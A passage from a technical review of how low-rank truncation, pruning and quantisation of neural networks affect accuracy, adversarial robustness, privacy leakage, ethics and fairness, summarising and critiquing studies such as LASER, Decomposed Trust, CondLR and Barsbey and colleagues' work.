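Trying hundreds of truncations and keeping the best sometimes produces an apparent gain by luck. Testing on held-out questions guards against this. On CounterFact, Sharma and colleagues chose the settings using about 13,000 prompts and ran the final test on about 53,000 others. At 24 percent accuracy, chance variation on the first set is about 0.4 points, so picking the best of several hundred candidates might inflate the score on that set by 1 or 2 points. It could not produce an 11-point gain on the held-out prompts.

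Different wordings of the same fact may have ended up in both sets, so some of the facts in the test may not have been new. This probably matters little, because the search chooses only three settings and can hardly memorise individual answers.

The evidence is weaker for small tasks. Epistemic reasoning has 2,000 questions, of which 1,600 are used for testing, so chance variation in the score is about 1.2 points. GPT-J's gain on this task was also 1.2 points.

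A more practical limitation is that the search needs labelled questions from the task, so someone who doesn't know what questions the model will be asked cannot run it. The abstract describes LASER as requiring no additional data, which is true of the truncation but not of the search. A fair comparison would give the original model the same labelled questions, for example to choose a better prompt.

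Later work supports the importance of late feed-forward layers. In *TRAWL*, Luo, Patel and colleagues (2024) stacked several weight matrices into a three-dimensional array and approximated them together. Working on one layer at a time, they raised GPT-J's accuracy on WikidataQA from 51.8 to 68.1 percent, slightly above LASER's 65.9 percent. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 28.0 to 43.5 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for LASER. They tried a wide range of ranks, so these best scores may be optimistic unless they chose the rank using separate questions.

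When Luo and colleagues approximated every feed-forward layer of GPT-J together, accuracy fell considerably. They also divided RoBERTa into thirds:

| Feed-forward layers approximated in RoBERTa | WikidataQA | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 64.6% |
| First third | 0.2% | 55.2% |
| Middle third | 4.2% | 52.2% |
| Last third | 31.5% | 63.4% |

Even in the last third, the approximation helped on one task and slightly hurt performance on the other. *TRAWL* measures accuracy on ordinary questions and does not include a paraphrase test. Elichi and Jbilou (2026), in *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, also extend LASER to arrays of matrices, aiming to save memory and computation.

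### Adversarial wording after compression

LASER changes one matrix to improve a particular task, but engineers mostly use low-rank methods to shrink the whole model. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2026) examined how compressing a whole model this way affects robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness. Its experiments mainly used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, with some tests on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

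The comparison covered three methods. Plain SVD truncation was the simplest. FWSVD, the weighted factorisation of Hsu and colleagues, is meant to protect the weights that matter most for a task. Basel combines truncation with retraining by learning new singular values on a task. Each method kept 70, 50 or 30 percent of the parameters.

The researchers used three GLUE tasks for clean text. The tasks are to decide whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). For adversarial text, they used AdvGLUE++, which contains such examples altered with misspellings, synonyms and other changes that should not affect the answer.

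The first version of the study, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), also titled *Decomposed Trust*, gives clean and adversarial accuracies as well as the drops. It also contains what looks like a labelling error. In the main comparison, the figures for the full base model are identical to those in the appendix for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The table below includes both models, with the appendix figures for the base model. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy:

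| LLaMA-2 13B | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full base model | 92.9 / 74.1% | 73.8 / 36.3% | 17.9 / 11.1% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 52.0 / 26.2% | 21.9 / 15.1% | 50.3 / 25.7% |
| SVD, 70% kept | 89.4 / 72.1% | 35.3 / 18.9% | 33.4 / 31.1% |
| SVD, 50% kept | 73.0 / 53.4% | 30.7 / 20.7% | 2.2 / 5.4% |
| SVD, 30% kept | 2.4 / 6.0% | 13.0 / 11.4% | 29.0 / 15.6% |
| FWSVD, 70% kept | 90.2 / 74.8% | 24.5 / 18.9% | 52.9 / 27.4% |
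| FWSVD, 50% kept | 62.6 / 32.5% | 33.9 / 20.3% | 45.1 / 22.2% |
| FWSVD, 30% kept | 60.0 / 54.1% | 20.1 / 15.3% | 27.6 / 17.6% |
| Basel, 70% kept | 78.0 / 74.5% | 23.6 / 18.0% | 37.8 / 19.6% |
| Basel, 50% kept | 81.7 / 68.2% | 27.8 / 16.6% | 17.1 / 10.7% |
| Basel, 30% kept | 22.3 / 22.9% | 12.0 / 10.0% | 31.8 / 14.1% |

Only two of the nine compressed models have higher adversarial accuracy than the full base model on SST-2, both by less than 1 point. None does better on QQP, where the best is 15.6 points lower. Seven do better on MNLI, but the base model is a poor baseline there because its clean accuracy is only 17.9 percent, worse than random guessing among the three possible answers.

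The results are quite different if we use the model fine-tuned on mathematics as the baseline. Seven of the nine compressed models then have higher adversarial accuracy than the baseline on SST-2 and seven on QQP, but only two on MNLI. Asante and colleagues describe the compressed models as versions of the base model, so the base model seems the natural baseline. However, if any compression method included training on mathematics, that training would explain part of the difference from the base model.

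A model with low accuracy can look robust if it is judged only by how much accuracy it loses under attack. On QQP, the base model loses 37.5 points under attack, while the SVD model with half its parameters loses only 9.9. Yet the base model is far more accurate on the adversarial questions, at 36.3 percent against 20.7 percent. The uncompressed 7-billion-parameter base model is an even clearer case. It loses 0.14 points on SST-2, but its clean accuracy is only 0.52 percent.

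Scores this low on a two-answer task mean that a model rarely gives a usable answer, since guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect how well each model follows the required answer format rather than how robust it is to altered wording.

The most favourable result for compression is on SST-2, where FWSVD with 70 percent of the parameters has clean accuracy 2.6 points below the full base model's and adversarial accuracy 0.8 points above it. Mild compression seems to have preserved robustness on this task, but it did not on QQP. The abstract of the 2026 version describes robustness as generally enhanced, but these figures better fit the body's description of the effect as mixed but often positive.

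For Qwen2.5-7B, Asante and colleagues report only drops in score. The model compressed to half its parameters dropped 0.015 points on SST-2, 0.020 on QQP and 2.33 on MNLI, while the full model dropped 21.9, 63.4 and 23.7. The compressed model's drops may be small only because it could no longer do the tasks, as happened to some of the LLaMA-2 models.

### Attacks written for other models

AdvGLUE++ is a fixed collection of texts written to fool particular language models. Asante and colleagues give the example of Alpaca, a version of the original LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. Nobody searched for wording that would fool the compressed LLaMA-2 models, so the experiment measures how well existing attacks carry over to them. Such attacks are easier to withstand than new ones designed for the compressed models.

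Under adversarial wording, the accuracy of the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B on SST-2 fell from 87.6 to 46.1 percent, while the base model scored 74.1 percent. Asante and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions makes a model more fragile. Another possible explanation is that attacks developed on an instruction-following model work better on similar models. Searching for new attacks against each model would help to separate the two explanations.

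The researchers also examined which parts of the network respond most to adversarial text. For each type of matrix, they estimated its influence on the loss from the layer's output and the gradient of the loss, first on clean text and then on adversarial text. The embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, showed the largest change in influence in all four LLaMA-2 models tested, and the down-projection was always among the top four. These matrices may need careful treatment, but a large change in influence does not show whether truncating a matrix would help or hurt. Testing that would require compressing one type of matrix at a time and repeating the attacks.

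### Personal data, ethics and fairness

Compression had opposite effects on two kinds of privacy. It reduced the leakage of memorised training data. Asante and colleagues tested this by giving models text from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and checking whether they continued with real email addresses. With 200 tokens of context, the full base model leaked information in 1.9 percent of cases, while the models that kept 50 or 70 percent of their parameters leaked it in less than 0.8 percent.

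The second test put personal details in a conversation and then prompted the model for them. Without examples in the prompt, the full base model revealed the details 5.7 percent of the time, and the compressed models did so 26 to 57 percent of the time. Examples showing that such information should be protected reduced the leaks, but the compressed models still revealed it 13 to 29 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for the full model. When the examples encouraged disclosure, all the models leaked the details at similar rates, about 29 to 34 percent.

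These results leave open whether truncation removes alignment, a risk that Staats and colleagues raised after finding that small singular values matter more in fine-tuned models. The compressed models came from the base version of LLaMA-2, which had little alignment training. The uncompressed chat version revealed no personal details when the prompt contained no examples, so compressing it and repeating the test would be more informative.

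For ethics, the researchers asked the models whether everyday actions, described briefly, were morally wrong. Without examples in the prompt, the full base model answered 46.0 percent correctly, the model compressed by SVD to 70 percent of its parameters scored 36.4 percent, and every other compressed model scored below 1 percent. With examples, the model compressed by FWSVD to 70 percent of its parameters reached 77.1 percent, while the full model fell to 1.8 percent. The full model probably mishandled the format. Asante and colleagues attribute the reversal to sensitivity to the prompt, not to better moral judgement in the compressed models.

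When the models were also told to treat immoral actions as acceptable, the full base model misclassified 22.3 percent of the immoral actions. FWSVD at 70 percent misclassified 0.6 percent, but SVD at 70 percent misclassified 56.4 percent. Six of the nine compressed models refused to answer. Refusing every question avoids this kind of error but makes a model useless for the task.

The fairness test used descriptions of people from a US census dataset. The full base model had an accuracy of 98.0 percent and a gap in error rates between demographic groups of 0.05, apparently in percentage points. With SVD at 70 percent, accuracy fell to 74.8 percent and the gap rose to 4.67. With Basel at 30 percent, accuracy fell to 40.3 percent and the gap rose to 18.72. Basel at 50 percent had an accuracy of 75.0 percent but a gap of only 0.07, so accuracy declined more consistently than fairness did.

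### Pruning and quantisation

*Decomposed Trust* followed a similar study of other compression methods, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, in which Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested pruning and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). They applied five methods to three language models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including adversarial robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness.

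In these tests, quantisation to 4 bits largely preserved the behaviour of the original models, while pruning half the weights did substantial damage. Pruning half the weights also saves less memory than quantising from 16 to 4 bits, which saves about three quarters. Moderate quantisation even improved some scores for ethics and fairness, but reducing the weights to 3 bits made the models considerably less trustworthy. Quantisation may have done less harm than pruning because it rounds every weight slightly and deletes none of them.

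These language models are all old and small by 2026 standards. GPT-J dates from 2021, LLaMA-2 from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the largest model in the low-rank experiments has 14 billion parameters. Many of the base models could barely do the tasks before compression. Current models answer such questions far more reliably, so they may gain less from suppressing common words, and a drop in their accuracy would be easier to interpret.

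## Low-rank weights under adversarial attack

Truncation leaves a layer's largest singular value unchanged, but training a network to be low-rank can make that value grow. Image networks trained this way often keep their clean accuracy but become easier to attack. Some experiments have found that low-rank training makes networks harder to attack, and the main difference seems to be whether the training also shrinks the weights.

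### Fewer directions doing the same work

Savostianova and colleagues measure sensitivity in relative terms, as the percentage by which the output can change when the input changes by 1 percent of its length. For a matrix, they use the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. A matrix with singular values 10 and 2 has a condition number of 5, so a 1 percent change in the input can change the output by 5 percent. This happens when the input lies along the direction that the matrix scales by 2 and the perturbation lies along the direction it scales by 10.

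For a whole network, the relative change is at most the product of the condition numbers of all the weight matrices and activation functions. This bound is useful only if the activation functions have finite condition numbers. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, meets this requirement. Ordinary ReLU does not, because it can turn a large input into an output close to zero, where even a small change is large in relative terms.

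A low-rank layer has fewer directions than a full one for reaching the same accuracy. Savostianova and colleagues argue that its singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters, which raises its condition number. When they trained LeNet5 on MNIST, the condition numbers of its four internal layers grew moderately in the full network but drastically under three forms of low-rank training, each with 80 percent fewer parameters.

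The condition number can be misleading for low-rank layers because it excludes singular values of zero. Suppose a layer keeps x₁ and deletes x₂. Its only non-zero singular value is 1, so its condition number is 1, the best possible. Yet if the input is (0.01, 1), adding 0.01 to x₁ changes the input by about 1 percent and doubles the output. The condition number therefore bounds the relative change in output only for inputs that lie within the directions the layer keeps.

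### A narrow band for the singular values

The remedy of Savostianova and colleagues, CondLR, forces a layer's singular values to be nearly equal. The layer stores its weights as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, so the singular values of the small matrix S are also those of the whole layer. Each training step works as follows:

1. Update U and V, then restore their perpendicular, unit-length columns.
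2. Update S and calculate the root mean square s of its singular values.
3. Set ε = τs/(2 + τ), where τ is a chosen tolerance.
4. Move every singular value outside the band from s − ε to s + ε to the nearer end of the band.

The condition number is then at most 1 + τ. Suppose S has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and τ is 0.1. Their root mean square is 2.65 and the band runs from 2.52 to 2.77, so the new singular values are 2.77, 2.52 and 2.52. Truncating the same matrix to rank 2 would set the 1 to zero and leave the 4 and the 2 unchanged.

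The researchers attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. The limit on the change was 0.006 for CIFAR-10 and 0.06 for MNIST, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack:

| Training method | Parameters removed | VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 on MNIST |
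|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full network | 0% | 90.9 / 46.4% | 99.1 / 93.3% |
| Full network, all condition numbers 1 (Cayley SGD) | 0% | 89.7 / 45.1% | 98.7 / 95.0% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0 / 38.6% | 98.7 / 90.9% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2 / 52.1% | 98.7 / 96.7% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3 / 41.6% | 98.8 / 95.8% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1 / 32.3% | 98.4 / 86.9% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6 / 37.6% | 98.8 / 94.8% |
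| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5 / 42.4% | 98.8 / 95.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the plain low-rank network with half the parameters is within 1 point of the full network on clean images but almost 8 points behind under attack. When τ is 0.1, CondLR is more accurate under attack than the full network.

However, the condition number cannot fully explain robustness. With half the parameters and τ = 0, every layer has the ideal condition number of 1, but accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is more than 10 points lower than with τ = 0.1. The full network with condition numbers of 1 is also slightly less robust on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary one. The best τ depends on how many parameters were removed, so quoting the best result in each case makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

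The attack was also mild. FGSM takes only one step, and a change of 0.006 is about 1.5/255, roughly a fifth of the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A stronger attack might change the ranking.

### Concentration at a fixed Frobenius norm

Barsbey and colleagues explain the same vulnerability without using the condition number. They call a layer spectrally compressible if a few singular values dominate the rest. They measure this with ε, the share of the singular values' sum that comes from all but the k largest. For the singular values 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 with k = 2, ε is 1/10. For the same k, a smaller ε means a more compressible layer.

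Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves ε unchanged, so compressibility alone puts no limit on the spectral norm. Barsbey and colleagues therefore relate the two at a given Frobenius norm. For an h by h matrix, they prove that the spectral norm σ₁ satisfies

√((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖F ≤ σ₁ ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖F.

The spread β is the fraction by which the kth singular value falls short of the largest, so β is zero if the top k are equal. Take a 100 by 100 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10, and suppose it has k equal singular values and no others:

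| k | Spectral norm | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Concentrating a layer's total energy in four directions instead of 100 makes its worst-case gain five times as large. The root-mean-square gain for random noise stays at 1 because the Frobenius norm has not changed. At a fixed Frobenius norm, a compressible layer is therefore more vulnerable to an attacker without being more robust to random noise.

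The lower limit forces the spectral norm up. It still applies if the other singular values are small but not zero. With k = 4 and ε = 0.05, the lower limit is 4.3. The upper limit is less informative because it exceeds 10 for small k, although the spectral norm of a matrix cannot exceed its Frobenius norm.

Barsbey and colleagues extend the upper limit to a network by multiplying the limits for all the layers and adding a correction for each pair of neighbouring layers. The correction is small when the strong output directions of one layer overlap little with the strong input directions of the next, because an amplified perturbation then shrinks before it reaches the logits. For a two-class classifier, the result limits how much an attack can increase the loss.

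They tested this limit on networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained at various ranks to classify MNIST digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The calculated limit had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack. It was about ten times too large, so it is useful for ranking these networks but not for predicting the damage. The networks shared one design and differed mainly in rank, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than across different designs.

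### Sensitive directions in trained networks

If the explanation is right, attacks on a compressible network should concentrate on its few strongest directions. Barsbey and colleagues first checked this on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. They added a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This penalty favours a few dominant singular values but also shrinks the weights, so they reset the layer's Frobenius norm to the same value at every training step.

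A stronger penalty allowed deeper truncation without loss of performance, but accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the layer's dominant input directions and caused a larger change in the hidden layer's output relative to that output's length.

In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the adversarial perturbations for 100 images were spread over all 20 leading input directions in the ordinary network but concentrated on a few in the compressible network. In one example, projected gradient descent settled on a very strong direction by its sixth step. Hiding the weights gives little protection, because an attack that could see only the logits, and had to estimate the gradient from random perturbations, also found the sensitive directions after about 200 steps.

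Larger networks behaved the same way. Barsbey and colleagues reduced the rank of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. As the rank fell, robust accuracy fell both in absolute terms and relative to clean accuracy, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the result.

They found a related effect when a few neurons, rather than a few singular components, dominated each layer. They produced such networks with a penalty that pushes whole rows of the weight matrix towards zero. Their clearest figures come from Swin, a vision transformer, which they fine-tuned to read house numbers in photographs. With the strongest penalty, clean accuracy fell only from 88.9 to 87.5 percent, while robust accuracy fell from 38.4 to 8.3 percent. Weak penalties did much less damage, and in ResNet18 a weak penalty slightly raised robustness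 before stronger ones reduced it.

For networks without adversarial training, the researchers used a quarter of the standard attack limits. At the full limit of 8/255, an ordinary vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had zero robust accuracy, which would have hidden any further harm from compressibility.

Adversarial training, with attacked images making up half of each batch, raised robust accuracy overall, but accuracy still fell as compressibility rose. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while encouraging a few neurons to dominate. They then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10. Networks that had been more compressible on the first task were also less robust on the second.

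A more specific test uses universal adversarial perturbations, each of which is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. Raising the Frobenius norm of the layers made ordinary attacks more effective but did not make the network vulnerable to universal ones. Raising compressibility at a fixed Frobenius norm did both. This fits the explanation, because a dominant direction in the weights is the same for every image. Conversely, training ResNet18 on universal perturbations made the dominant neurons more equal in size than ordinary adversarial training did.

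### Truncating a finished network

Most of these experiments compare networks that were trained differently, with their scale controlled. To see how this differs from truncation, consider again the 100 by 100 layer with singular values 10, 5 and ninety-eight 1s:

| | Worst-case gain | Root-mean-square gain | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 10 | 1.49 | 10 |
| Truncated to rank 2 | 10 | 1.12 | 2 |
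| Truncated, then scaled up to the original Frobenius norm | 13.4 | 1.49 | 2 |

Barsbey and colleagues' bound predicts a larger spectral norm only for the third row, where the Frobenius norm stays the same. Plain truncation lowers the Frobenius norm and adds no new large direction, so it does not create the vulnerability that low-rank training can. However, it leaves in place any sensitive direction the network already had.

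A lower condition number after truncation is not evidence of robustness. In the example, truncation lowers it from 10 to 2 by removing the smallest singular values, but the layer amplifies the worst perturbation as much as before.

Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that compression can have several effects at once. It may concentrate a layer's response in a few directions, which helps an attacker. It may also reduce the Frobenius norm, weaken the alignment between layers or block directions that real data do not use, all of which could help the defender. Their experiments isolate the first effect, but how truncation after training changes a network's robustness depends mostly on the others.

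Their pruning experiments are closer to the practical question because they actually remove filters. They adversarially trained two versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one with a penalty that made its filters easier to prune, then removed a growing share of the filters from each layer. The penalised network never matched the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network, on either clean or attacked images. But the ordinary network's accuracy fell much faster as pruning increased, and at high pruning rates the penalised network was considerably more accurate on both kinds of image. Someone who must remove most of a network's filters may therefore prefer the penalised network, even though it starts out less robust.

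Fine-tuning after pruning also caused robust accuracy to fall much faster than clean accuracy as more filters were removed, even when the fine-tuning included attacked images. Testing only on clean images would not reveal this difference.

Barsbey and colleagues found ways to reduce the damage. They varied the share of filters removed from each layer so that every layer lost the same fraction of its total weight. During training, they also penalised differences in size among the largest 5 percent of filters. Together, these changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. In a separate experiment, weakening the alignment between neighbouring layers also made compressible networks more robust.

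### Penalising unequal singular values

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replace the hard band of CondLR with a penalty. Their method also stores each layer as USVᵀ and adds a multiple of the following quantity to the training loss:

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖F

Here α² is the average of the squared singular values of S, and I is the identity matrix. R is zero when all the singular values are equal and grows as their squares become more spread out. S is small, so the penalty adds little computation to training.

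A small R guarantees a small condition number, provided the smallest singular value σᵣ is not too close to zero. R² is the sum of the squared distances of the σᵢ² from their average, so σ₁² and σᵣ² can differ by at most √2·R. The logarithm of the condition number σ₁/σᵣ is half the logarithm of σ₁²/σᵣ², which is at most (σ₁² − σᵣ²)/(2σᵣ²). Combining the two gives

σ₁/σᵣ ≤ exp(R/(√2·σᵣ²)).

If S has singular values 1.2 and 1, R is 0.31 and the bound on the condition number is 1.25, close to the true value of 1.2. If the singular values are 2 and 1, the bound is 4.5 but the true value is 2. The bound is therefore much tighter when the singular values are similar.

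The training method keeps σᵣ away from zero by repeated truncation. In each cycle, it temporarily expands each layer with new directions that could reduce the loss, trains S for ten steps with the penalty, then deletes the smallest singular values. The rank can therefore change during training, whereas CondLR needs a fixed rank for each layer. Truncation helps here because the remaining weights can adapt to it and the penalty stops the largest singular values from growing much larger than the rest.

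Schotthöfer and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes. One layer of a VGG16 network trained on UCM had a condition number of 1.97 in the full version and 3.38 after low-rank training without the penalty. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a one-step gradient attack of strength 0.1. The compression rates are for the version with the penalty, and those without it are similar:

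| Data and network | Parameters removed | Full network | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG16 | 95.8% | 94.4 / 76.4% | 93.9 / 72.4% | 94.6 / 78.7% |
| UCM, VGG11 | 94.6% | 94.2 / 78.7% | 93.7 / 67.6% | 93.6 / 73.0% |
| UCM, vision transformer | 87.9% | 96.7 / 92.2% | 96.4 / 82.1% | 96.4 / 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 94.2% | 89.8 / 63.8% | 89.2 / 59.6% | 89.5 / 62.1% |
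| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 94.7% | 88.3 / 64.2% | 88.1 / 55.8% | 88.0 / 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 75.2% | 95.4 / 63.7% | 95.4 / 61.6% | 94.7 / 69.3% |

Without the penalty, all six low-rank networks are less robust than the full ones, although their clean accuracy is almost the same. The penalty makes every low-rank network more robust, but only two become more robust than their full versions. At strength 0.3, only the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 does so, while the vision transformer on UCM reaches 69.9 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for its full version. These results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers report the penalty strength that worked best for each attack.

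The full networks in the table had no penalty. When Schotthöfer and colleagues applied it to the full VGG16 on UCM, accuracy under attack rose to 86.3 percent at strength 0.1 and 68.0 percent at strength 0.3, compared with 78.7 and 53.3 percent for the low-rank version with the penalty. The full network's clean accuracy was 2 points lower than the low-rank version's. The penalty can make a compressed network as robust as an ordinary full one, but in this comparison the low-rank network was still less robust than a full network with the same penalty.

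Some of the most impressive results are probably due to a weak attack. Under the Mixup attack, the low-rank VGG16 with the penalty kept 81.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.1 percent for the full network. Mixup could change each input value by up to 0.75, yet the one-step attack, limited to 0.3, reduced the same low-rank design's accuracy to 32.8 percent. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so Mixup must have missed many changes that would have caused errors.

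The researchers also created attacks on the full VGG16 and tested them on the low-rank versions. Under the strongest attack, the full network had 33.2 percent accuracy on UCM, while the low-rank networks had 76.0 percent without the penalty and 84.8 percent with it. An attacker with access to the low-rank network would do much more damage, as the table shows.

### Experiments in which low rank helped

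Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They observed that adversarial training tended to make some weight matrices sparser and closer to low-rank, and asked whether inducing these properties directly would make a network robust.

Langenberg and colleagues prove that projecting a linear classifier's weights onto the subspace containing the data never reduces its robustness to attacks that can change each input number only by a limited amount, provided the projection does not increase the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is a version of the earlier point that a linear classifier loses nothing when truncation removes only directions absent from the data.

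The experiments penalised the nuclear norm of the weights to favour low rank and their absolute values to favour sparsity. They used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST and a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST. With changes to each pixel limited to 0.05, attacks fooled the networks trained without these penalties on nearly all the images they had classified correctly. The penalties reduced this share substantially. For Fashion-MNIST, increasing the nuclear-norm penalty while keeping the sparsity penalty the same reduced it further.

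Adversarial training still worked better than the penalties, which also reduced clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 90.4 percent to 84.0 percent with the strongest nuclear-norm penalty, compared with 86.4 percent after adversarial training. The share of images fooled excludes those the network already misclassified, so it may overstate the gain in robust accuracy.

Both penalties also shrink the weights, and Langenberg and colleagues do not mention holding the weights' size constant, so the largest singular value may have fallen along with the rank. Barsbey and colleagues used a penalty on whole neurons that also shrank the weights, and they saw the two effects compete. Robustness rose slightly when the penalty was very weak, then fell as the penalty grew and a few neurons came to dominate. Shrinkage could also explain the gains on Fashion-MNIST, but confirming this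 would require repeating the experiment with a fixed Frobenius norm.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested the claims of Langenberg and colleagues on a larger network, ResNet-18. To lower the rank, they repeatedly truncated the weight matrices of a trained network and retrained it. To raise the effective rank, they capped the largest singular values and fine-tuned the network. They attacked the results on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of projected gradient descent:

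| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with truncation | 94.4% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with capping | 93.7% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.3% | 35.4% |
| Adversarial, with truncation | 78.3% | 73.2% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial, with capping | 80.0% | 74.9% | 35.6% |

Truncation with retraining lowered robust accuracy by half a point at 1/255 after ordinary training, and by 1 to 2 points after adversarial training. A version of ResNet-18 without residual connections gave similar results. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that low rank does not imply robustness. The losses are much smaller than those in the low-rank networks of Savostianova and colleagues, perhaps because the retraining repaired some of the damage or the truncation was milder.

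### Capping large singular values

Capping lowers every singular value above a threshold to that threshold, whereas truncation sets the smallest singular values to zero. Capping the 100 by 100 layer at 5 changes its singular values to 5, 5 and ninety-eight 1s. This halves the worst-case gain from 10 to 5 and reduces the root-mean-square gain from 1.49 to 1.22.

Capping large singular values is easy to confuse with deleting small ones because both begin with an SVD and a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning: Attacks on Fragile Neurons* (2022) describes its SVD step both as removing noise and as clamping values below a threshold, but its formula caps the singular values, replacing each σ with the smaller of σ and the threshold τ. With a threshold of 0.8, capping would change the singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, whereas deleting the values below the threshold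 would leave 3 and 1. The paper takes its threshold from Gavish and Donoho, who designed it for deletion.

The method applies this step only to first-layer filters that can be removed with little harm to accuracy, then scales up the remaining, "fragile" filters. After these changes to a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST, attacks affected the fragile filters most in a smaller share of images. This result describes where the attacks act, but the experiment gives no accuracy under attack for the modified network, so it is weak evidence for capping and no evidence for truncation.

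Goldblum and colleagues tested capping more directly and found that it raised robust accuracy by less than 1 point after adversarial training, but lowered it by 10 points at 1/255 after ordinary training. One possible reason for the drop is that ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which can scale a layer's output back up after capping has reduced it. The weaker directions would then have more influence than before, including any that respond mainly to perturbations. Measuring each layer's gain together with its normalisation, before and after capping, would test this explanation.

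## Pruned weights and filters under adversarial attack

Mild pruning followed by retraining sometimes makes an image network slightly harder to attack. Heavy pruning usually makes it easier to attack, and this can happen before clean accuracy falls. Some of the most favourable results come from tests with weak attacks. Almost every experiment also retrains the network after pruning, so removing the weights may explain only part of the change in robustness.

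### How deleting weights changes a layer's sensitivity

If an attacker can change each input to a layer by at most ε, each output changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in its row of the weight matrix. Setting a weight to zero never raises this sum. It also lowers the Frobenius norm, which reduces the layer's average response to random noise, as low-rank truncation does.

Unlike truncation, however, deleting a single weight can raise the spectral norm. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every input by a factor of 1.41. If we delete the −1, the largest stretch rises to 1.62:

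| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest row sum | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 1.73 |
| Spectral norm | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Condition number | 1 | 2.62 |

The input (1, 1) shows why. The full matrix maps it to (2, 0) because the two weights in the second row cancel. Removing the −1 prevents this cancellation, so the output becomes (2, 1), which is longer.

Structured pruning avoids this problem. Removing a neuron or filter deletes a row of one matrix and the matching column of the next, and neither deletion can raise a spectral norm. But retraining may enlarge the remaining filters until the layer regains its original Frobenius norm. The layer then concentrates the same total energy in fewer directions, which Barsbey and colleagues linked to vulnerability.

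### Early evidence in favour of pruning

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, found that the effect of pruning a linear classifier depends on how we measure the size of the attack. Suppose a classifier chooses the positive class when 3x₁ + x₂ is above zero, so the input (1, 0.5) has a score of 3.5. An attacker who can change each number by the same amount needs to change each by 3.5/4 = 0.875 to bring the score to zero. The shortest perturbation that does so has length 3.5/√10 = 1.11. Deleting the smaller weight reduces the score to 3 and makes both distances 1, so the classifier resists the first attack better and the second worse.

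Their linear classifiers for MNIST digits behaved in much the same way. Pruning raised accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack. But for a classifier that separated 1s from 7s, the average length of the shortest successful perturbation fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of pruning.

Guo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of deep ReLU networks near a given input. The bound falls as a larger share of weights is deleted at random. But magnitude pruning is not random, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller constant, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

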